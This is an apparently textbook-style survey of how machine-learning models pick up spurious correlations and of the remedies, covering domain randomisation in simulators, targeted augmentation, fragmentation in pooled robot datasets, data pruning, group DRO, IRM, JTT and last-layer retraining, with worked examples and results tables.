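In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) explain why the number of sources matters. A few camera sites provide only a few pairings of scenery and animals, so some scenery will go with some species by chance. Even with unlimited photographs from those sites, we could measure the existing pairings more precisely but would not get any new ones.

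### Randomised simulators

In a simulator, a developer can change the scenery at no cost in labour. Domain randomisation means drawing the irrelevant properties of a scene at random while the simulator generates training data. Suppose an observation $o(x, e)$ depends on relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture. Training then looks for the model $f$ that minimises

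$$\mathbb{E}_e\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, e}\,\big[\ell(f(o(x, e)), y)\big]$$

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) points out that randomizing a feature $e$ in the training data encourages the model to ignore $e$ if the answer $y$ is independent of $e$. This condition fails if a simulator draws cows on a thousand shades of green and camels on a thousand shades of brown, because the background varies widely but still predicts the animal.

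In an early success, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on simulated images to locate simple geometric objects on a table from one camera image. Each simulated image had new textures, lights and camera position, and up to ten other objects on the table. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. The target's texture was random too, so only its shape and size could identify it. On real images the networks were accurate to about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of them picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials.

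Tobin and colleagues also tested which kinds of variation mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell significantly if the simulator had fewer than 1,000 textures. At 1,000 textures, 10,000 images worked about as well as 1,000. Leaving the other objects out of training raised the error from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm when the real table was cluttered, but leaving out random image noise hardly mattered.

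These experiments varied only what the camera saw. Developers can also randomise friction, masses and delays, which helps when a policy relies on the exact physics of one simulator. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), randomising both physics and appearance let a robot hand trained in simulation turn objects between its fingers. With a version of this method that widened the ranges as the policy improved, a robot hand later manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. Physics randomisation was not enough for a four-legged robot. Its developers had to model its motors better first, and then randomise only what they were still unsure of.

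A recent test separates the factors. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained OpenVLA-OFT on simulated demonstrations of five two-armed tasks and ran it on a real robot. Every setting had 100 demonstrations per task, so the settings differed in variety and not in amount. These are averages over the five tasks:

| Randomised in simulation | Success on the real robot |
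|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the camera position and table height helped most. Part of that gain probably comes from extra practice rather than from removing shortcuts, because a robot that trains at several table heights also makes reaches it would otherwise never make. The background result is better evidence that breaking a spurious correlation helps, since a new tablecloth requires no new movement. Changing the background at every time step instead of once per demonstration raised real-world success by a further 2 to 13 points, depending on the task.

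### Edited images

Outside a simulator, developers can edit the images they have. Augmentation adds altered copies of training examples with their labels unchanged, and it breaks a correlation only if the alteration reaches the spurious feature. A mirrored photograph of a cow on grass is another photograph of a cow on grass. Pasting the cow onto a random background does break the link. (In CoinRun, covering random parts of the screen improved scores on new levels, though it targeted no particular feature.)

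The edit must also preserve the information the model needs. In camera-trap photos, Gao and colleagues note, the details of a background are spurious but the habitat is informative, because wild elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. When the animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best evidence of its species. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds destroys this information, so the researchers pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. This varied the trees and rocks but roughly preserved the habitat.

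A second example is tumour detection in tissue images, where the colour of the stain varies between hospitals. Methods that try to remove every difference between hospitals can distort the shapes of cells, which a pathologist needs to see. Randomly shifting only the stain colour raised accuracy at unseen hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The gain on camera traps was much smaller, from 33.3% to 36.5%, perhaps because stain colour is easier to isolate than the spurious part of a landscape.

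### Data pooled from separate sources

Researchers often combine datasets from several laboratories to get variety, but this can create a correlation that was absent from each dataset. Suppose one team photographs 100 animals in a region where 90% are cows and 90% of the ground is grass, with no link between the two. It gets 81 cows on grass, 9 cows on sand, 9 camels on grass and 1 camel on sand. A second team photographs 100 animals where 90% are camels and 90% of the ground is sand, again with no link. Within each set, knowing the background doesn't help predict the animal. In the pooled 200 photographs, guessing "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right 82% of the time.

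Xing, Luo and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) that robot data has an extreme form of this problem. Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million recorded robot episodes, combines separately collected sub-datasets, most of them with fewer than ten tasks. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. The scene therefore identifies the sub-dataset, which narrows down the task. In a simulated test, three policies trained on the collection were asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three reached for a Coke can instead, as in a task found only in another sub-dataset.

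Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation, and they measure it by how much information the task $u$ and the irrelevant scene features $v$ share. For two sub-datasets with no tasks or scenes in common, and no link between task and scene inside either, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies (the variety, in bits) of the tasks and the scenes in both sub-datasets. With one task and one scene each, $C = 0$ and the result is 1, a perfect correlation. With four equally common tasks and four scenes each, $C = 8$ and it falls to a third. But the scene still reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, so more variety inside each one dilutes the correlation without removing it.

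Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the spurious correlation, but only if the shared items also occur in similar proportions. The two photographers above share both animals and both backgrounds, yet animal and background are strongly correlated in their pooled data. So the bound that Xing and colleagues derive, which reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and scenes, can't be right in general.

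The controlled experiments support the main idea independently of the bound. In the LIBERO simulator, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in which each range of camera angles went with its own object positions, then tested each range with the other's positions. All three models they tested, including the pretrained $\pi_0$, initially relied entirely on the camera angle. They had some success on the swapped pairings when the researchers widened the range of angles inside each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together.

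More variety hurt performance when it introduced a new correlation. Raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, with a separate angle for each task, reduced one model's success rate on the crossed tests to zero.

Researchers trained $\pi_0$ on a real robot to pick up a tissue bag seen from the left camera and a snack bag seen from the right. When the cameras were swapped, it succeeded in 20% of trials and often went for the wrong bag. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75%, and the model stopped going for the wrong bag. The new data never showed either bag from the other camera, but it paired the left view with a second task, so the model needed the instruction to tell the two tasks apart. A separate remedy, generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position, raised success from 20% to 55%. With only ten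 trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

The same trade-off arises with hospital X-rays. Compton, Zhang and colleagues found in *When More is Less* (2023) that adding a second hospital's X-rays could make a classifier worse, even when it made the training data more like the test data. In the pooled images, the disease was correlated with the hospital. Balancing the data removed this correlation but helped only in some cases.

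### Removing a few examples

Developers can also weaken a correlation by discarding data. Subsampling discards majority examples at random, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, show that a few of those examples can cause most of a model's reliance on the spurious feature.

The researchers drew a line through 100 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10 (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). When those were the 100 easiest pictures, the network relied on the line early in training and later stopped. When they were the 100 hardest, it went on to misclassify nearly every test picture from another class when the line was added. The result was similar on the language dataset MultiNLI, where they added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 sentence pairs labelled as contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2%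 when it was added to the easiest examples and 1.0% when it was added to the hardest.

Geometric skew would predict this, because the shortcut saves the most weight on the hardest examples.

The remedy is to prune the hardest examples that contain the spurious feature. In a set of celebrity photographs where only men wore glasses, removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% didn't help. On two standard benchmarks, pruning had these effects:

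| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, pruned | Average, ERM | Average, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 75.9% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

Mulchandani and Kim needed group labels for these benchmarks. A strong spurious feature makes even a hard-to-see waterbird easy to classify when it is on water. The hardest examples are therefore mostly those that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and pruning them would strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes in Waterbirds equal in size, which may account for part of the gain there. When the spurious correlation was weaker, as between men and glasses, pruning the hardest examples of each class worked without labels for who wore glasses.

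*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proposes a method that doesn't need group labels. One network learns the easy, mostly spurious patterns, and a second learns what the first leaves unexplained. Together they give each image separate difficulty scores for background and bird. Ordinary training on a well-chosen 10% of Waterbirds then raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points over training on the full dataset.

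Pruning the examples that cause a spurious correlation has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned such a correlation, removed the examples responsible, and trained the networks for another 70 passes through the remaining data. The learned correlation stayed about as strong.

### Choosing what to vary

Most of these methods require someone to know or guess the spurious feature, and fixing only one of several spurious features can make the model worse on some cases. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this for a linear model in which each feature adds its strength to the margin if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. Suppose the animal's shape has strength 1, the background 1.5, and a watermark that usually appears with cows 0.8. A cow on sand with the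 watermark has a margin of $1 - 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$, so the model classifies it correctly. If the developer randomises the watermark during training, the model ignores it, and the margin falls to $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model gets the same image wrong.

Alavi proves that the worst group can't lose accuracy this way. Not every shortcut needs attention. Randomising the background instead leaves a margin of at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ in every group. Deep networks trained on images with several artificial shortcuts showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

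Developers increasingly use generative models to make the edits, and such a model sometimes alters the animal along with the background. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples and one remaining shortcut agrees in a share $\rho$. In Alavi's model, every group stays correct only if the share of faulty edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the limit is 5.6%. If the edits cover every shortcut, $\rho$ is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. The risk is greatest when the remaining shortcut has no exceptions in the training data. In one simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it, though a penalty on the weights restored some tolerance to faulty edits. On real benchmarks, a procedure that found and made its own edits beat ERM on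 five of six datasets but did worse than exact edits.

Randomised factors can also predict the task by chance. If a laboratory records two tasks in two sessions each and picks one of two tablecloths at random for every session, the probability that the tablecloth predicts the task perfectly is one in eight. With ten such factors varying independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 74%, however many demonstrations each session contains. Factors can also change together over time. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, while the robot moved on to new tasks.

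More sessions reduce this risk but cost money on a real robot. In simulation, they mainly add training time. Xing and colleagues recommend holding the less important factors fixed and varying the important ones independently. This is cheaper, but the developer must then keep the less important factors fixed after training too. CoinRun is encouraging because moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem.

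## Changing the training objective so that the spurious feature is ignored

A developer who can't collect or edit data can change what training minimises. ERM counts every error equally, so a rule that uses the background and makes ten errors scores better than a rule that uses shape and makes twelve. The alternatives give some errors more weight or penalise the use of some features, which requires information that ERM doesn't use. Some methods require a label for the spurious feature of every training example. Others require only the source of each example, and a few require neither.

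### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires the group of every training example, meaning its combination of label and spurious feature. It replaces the average loss over all examples with the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Suppose the 12 unclear animals among the 100 photographs are six cows on grass and six camels on sand. The shape rule's worst-group error is then 6/45, or 13%, while the background rule's is 100%. Group DRO therefore favours the shape rule, even though that rule makes more errors in total.

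The worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimise directly. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$ instead. After drawing an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, their algorithm makes two updates:

1. It multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It changes the model's parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

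The two $\eta$s are step sizes. A group whose loss stays high gains weight, so its examples move the parameters further. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy on test images depended heavily on how the researchers limited the network's fit to the training data:

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

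Under the usual settings, both networks classified every training example correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing to improve. It still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but less than one point on CelebA and MultiNLI. The strong penalty, which was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds, kept the networks from fitting every example. Adding this penalty to ERM made the problem much worse, because ERM minimizes the average loss, which the rare groups hardly affect. Group DRO kept the training accuracy of those groups high under the same penalty.

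Accuracy also drops more between training and test for small groups. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. The amount added for a group of five photographs is three times that for a group of 45. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

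Reweighting the groups by their size is simpler than group DRO and came close to it on Waterbirds, at 88.0% against 91.4% when the researchers tuned both. On MultiNLI, reweighting reached only 64.8%, below both ERM at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%. Weights fixed in advance can overemphasise a group, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change. But Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that group information is available during training.

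### Features that work the same way in every environment

Developers more often know only where an example came from, such as the hospital or the camera. Using each source as a group isn't enough. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. Minimising the worst environment's error therefore still favours colour, whose worst error is 20%, over shape, whose worst error is 25%. Consistent with this, *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) reports that neither ERM nor group DRO did well on the task once the colours changed.

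Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes use of the difference between 80% and 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$, which turns them into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, IRM looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

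The constraint requires one classifier to be the best choice in every environment at once. Checking it exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero, so the penalty is positive.

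In the coloured-digit example, suppose a model outputs $h$ when its chosen feature points to label 1 and $-h$ when it points to label 0. If the feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples, the logistic loss is lowest at $h = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the digit's shape, that is 1.10 in both environments. For colour, it is 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second, so no single $h$ minimises the loss in both. The colour rule's loss on the pooled data is lowest at $h = 1.73$, where its squared derivatives add up to 0.015. Since the colour rule's total loss is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's, the shape rule scores better only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. Researchers generally use far larger values. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), $\lambda$ was 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then between 100 and a million.

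Arjovsky and colleagues tested the trained networks in a third environment, where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

Compared with standard training, IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given images without colour.

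### Spurious features that satisfy the constraint

Two environments were enough to rule out colour, but they may not be enough to rule out two spurious features. Suppose each image also has a coloured frame, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, the reverse of the digit's colour. Suppose also that the two colours err independently and the labels are balanced. A model could count how many of the colours point to label 1. In both environments, the colours are right with odds of $0.8 \times 0.9$ to $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 36 to 1, when they agree, and each label is equally likely when they disagree. The count therefore meets IRM's constraint. It is right 85% of the time, so IRM selects it over the digit's shape, but it fails when the colours' correlations with the label reverse.

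In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, IRM is sure to exclude the spurious features only if there are more training environments than spurious features. For nonlinear models, they show that a solution can nearly satisfy the IRM constraint and still behave like an ERM model when the test data differ enough from the training environments, which is the situation IRM is meant for.

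Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee covers linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. They had no equivalent guarantee for nonlinear models, but noted that two environments are often enough in practice.

A large penalty can also remove the core feature. A model that outputs zero for every image has a derivative of zero in every environment, so its penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the loss term to rule out such a model. But *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one way of training with IRMv1 ended with a loss of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST, in both training and testing, which is about $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives each label a probability of one half.

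### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, needs neither groups nor environments for its training data. It trains a weak first model, collects the set $E$ of training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model that counts those examples $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta \ \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

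If the first model learns the background rule for cows and camels, $E$ consists of the ten exceptions. With $\lambda = 5$, the background rule's ten errors count as 50, while the shape rule's twelve errors still count as 12.

This works only if the first model relies on the spurious feature. Networks often learn shortcuts first, but if the core feature is easier to learn, $E$ will contain mislabelled or unusually difficult examples, and the second model will concentrate on those. Any method without further information must make a similar assumption, as EIIL does when it guesses the environments, because the core feature can't be identified from pooled data alone. The method also fails if the first model trains long enough to memorise the exceptions, because $E$ is then empty.

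JTT also has settings to tune, and tuning them may require information that JTT doesn't use in training. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the original evaluations of methods such as JTT and group DRO often had plenty of minority examples for validation, which compares candidate models on data held out from training.

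### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each learned feature by a weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, assumes that an ERM network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. It keeps the learned features $\phi(x)$ fixed and fits new last-layer weights $v$ on a small set $B$ with equally many examples from each group:

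$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \sum_{i \in B} \ell(v \cdot \phi(x_i), y_i)$$

Chaudhuri and colleagues improved results on Waterbirds by retraining the last layer, which supports the assumption, at least for that dataset. The assumption fails if the shortcut has kept the network from learning the core feature at all, as in the XOR theorem, because the last layer then has nothing useful to reweight.

The set $B$ can be small. Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to group DRO's with a set a quarter the size of the training set. They recommend using examples that the network has not trained on. The smallest group limits the size of $B$, so only 20 of the 100 cow and camel photographs could go into it.

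### State variables with a stable link to reward

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies invariance to reinforcement learning. Its environments, like the levels Song and colleagues built, differ only in what the agent observes.

Their linear method selects the variables that the agent should use:

1. Find the variables that predict the reward through the same relationship in every training environment.
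2. For each variable found, find the variables that predict its next value in an equally stable way.
3. Repeat until no new variables turn up, and ignore the rest.

The second step is necessary because an agent has to predict future rewards too. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving.

The method judges stability by fitting a regression on each possible subset of variables in each environment and checking whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. With 20 variables there are over a million subsets, so the method is impractical for images. In a small test with three variables and three training environments, it correctly discarded one variable. A predictor that kept this variable made arbitrarily large errors when the researchers set the variable to extreme values.

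For richer observations, Zhang and colleagues train a network to extract features that predict the reward and help predict the next observation. They also train a second network to identify the environment from these features, and penalise the first network when the second succeeds. They tested this on an agent learning to swing up and balance a pole. The agent received a slightly noisy version of the true state, plus a noise-free copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. Its generalisation gap was much smaller than that of an agent trained on the pooled data or with an IRM penalty. In a related experiment, they found IRM "very brittle to tune".

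Hiding the environment can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the distribution of the core feature may differ between environments, and that forcing the distributions to match then enforces the wrong kind of invariance. Searching for stable links doesn't help either if the spurious feature is just as stable as the core feature, like the coin's position in the original CoinRun levels.

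### Comparisons with ordinary training

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who helped introduce IRM, found in 2020 that carefully tuned ERM performed as well as the specialised methods for handling new environments. Delzer and Bender cite several later benchmarks with mixed results. In some of them, ERM again did as well as the newer methods or better.

On Waterbirds, however, group DRO did outperform a well-tuned ERM. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM over the same range of settings, and its worst-group accuracy was only 63.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. But group DRO was given the exact group of every example, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods that are given only each example's source. The advantage over ERM seems to come largely from that extra information.

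Delzer and Bender tested what happens when minority examples are very scarce. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods that use tools for explaining a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, and gives every image the same value along it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction, and adds a penalty to the loss if moving along it changes the network's output.
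- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The tests used five image datasets. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. The other four paired a label with a spurious feature as follows: smiling with the boldness of a watermark, blond hair with gender, breast cancer with the colours typical of a hospital, and the maturity of ovarian follicles with their size. The first four datasets had two versions each. In one version, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the other, it appeared in half of one class and almost never in the other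 class. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The follicle dataset kept its natural proportions.

All the methods started from the same ERM networks. The table gives means over the nine versions. The first accuracy column weights the four groups equally, and the last column counts the versions in which a method did best on that measure.

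| Method | Information needed | Accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | Group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | A reliable teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

CFKD's lead should be discounted somewhat because Delzer and Bender both helped develop it, and because it had access to knowledge that no other method had. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. CFKD was also the most resource-intensive method, and on one version of the cancer images its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find the cause, partly because judging an altered tissue image takes a pathologist's expertise.

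Delzer and Bender's test put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, they held none back for DFR, so except on the follicles, it retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already trained on. The network usually classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On the follicles, with 93 images per group and a starting accuracy of 81.6%, DFR raised the accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO probably also had almost no loss to learn from, because the researchers applied it to finished networks instead of training with it from the start.

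Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels with SpRAy, which clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. It worked almost perfectly on Squares but gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. Among the cancer images, it picked out a black bar in a few pictures instead of the hospitals' colours. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers mostly drew the clusters by hand, already knowing what to look for. With inferred labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, lower than the uncorrected network's score.

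The study covers one network design and one known spurious feature per dataset, and it didn't test IRM or JTT.

### Choosing a model without data from the new environment

Every method here has settings, such as $\lambda$ or the number of training steps, and developers usually pick the values that score best in validation. If the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, this favours models that use the shortcut. One of Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images of tissue but 55.3% of balanced test images.

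Scoring each group separately helps only if each group has enough examples. With two validation images in a minority group, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a poor model gets each minority image right 30% of the time, it has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 50 such models and their results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one scores 100% on the group.

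Delzer and Bender ran into this problem repeatedly. On the follicle images, the version of P-ClArC with the best validation score reached 76.6% in the test, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. When RR-ClArC used inferred labels for the same images, validation scores were almost no help in predicting test scores. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had few settings to search and so fewer chances of a lucky score.

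Colored MNIST shows how ordinary validation can undo a change of objective. On images from the training environments, ERM scores about 87% and IRM about 71%. A developer who used this score to choose between them would pick ERM, and one who used it to tune $\lambda$ would tend to move $\lambda$ towards zero.

Developers can also choose $\lambda$ by holding out a whole training environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with one of three environments in an experiment on artificial data. On Colored MNIST, this would leave IRM with only one environment to learn from, and the held-out environment would still favour the colour rule. The colour rule scores 80% or 90% there, depending on which environment is held out, while the best shape rule scores 75%. A held-out environment helps reject the colour rule only if colour agrees with the label less often there than shape does.
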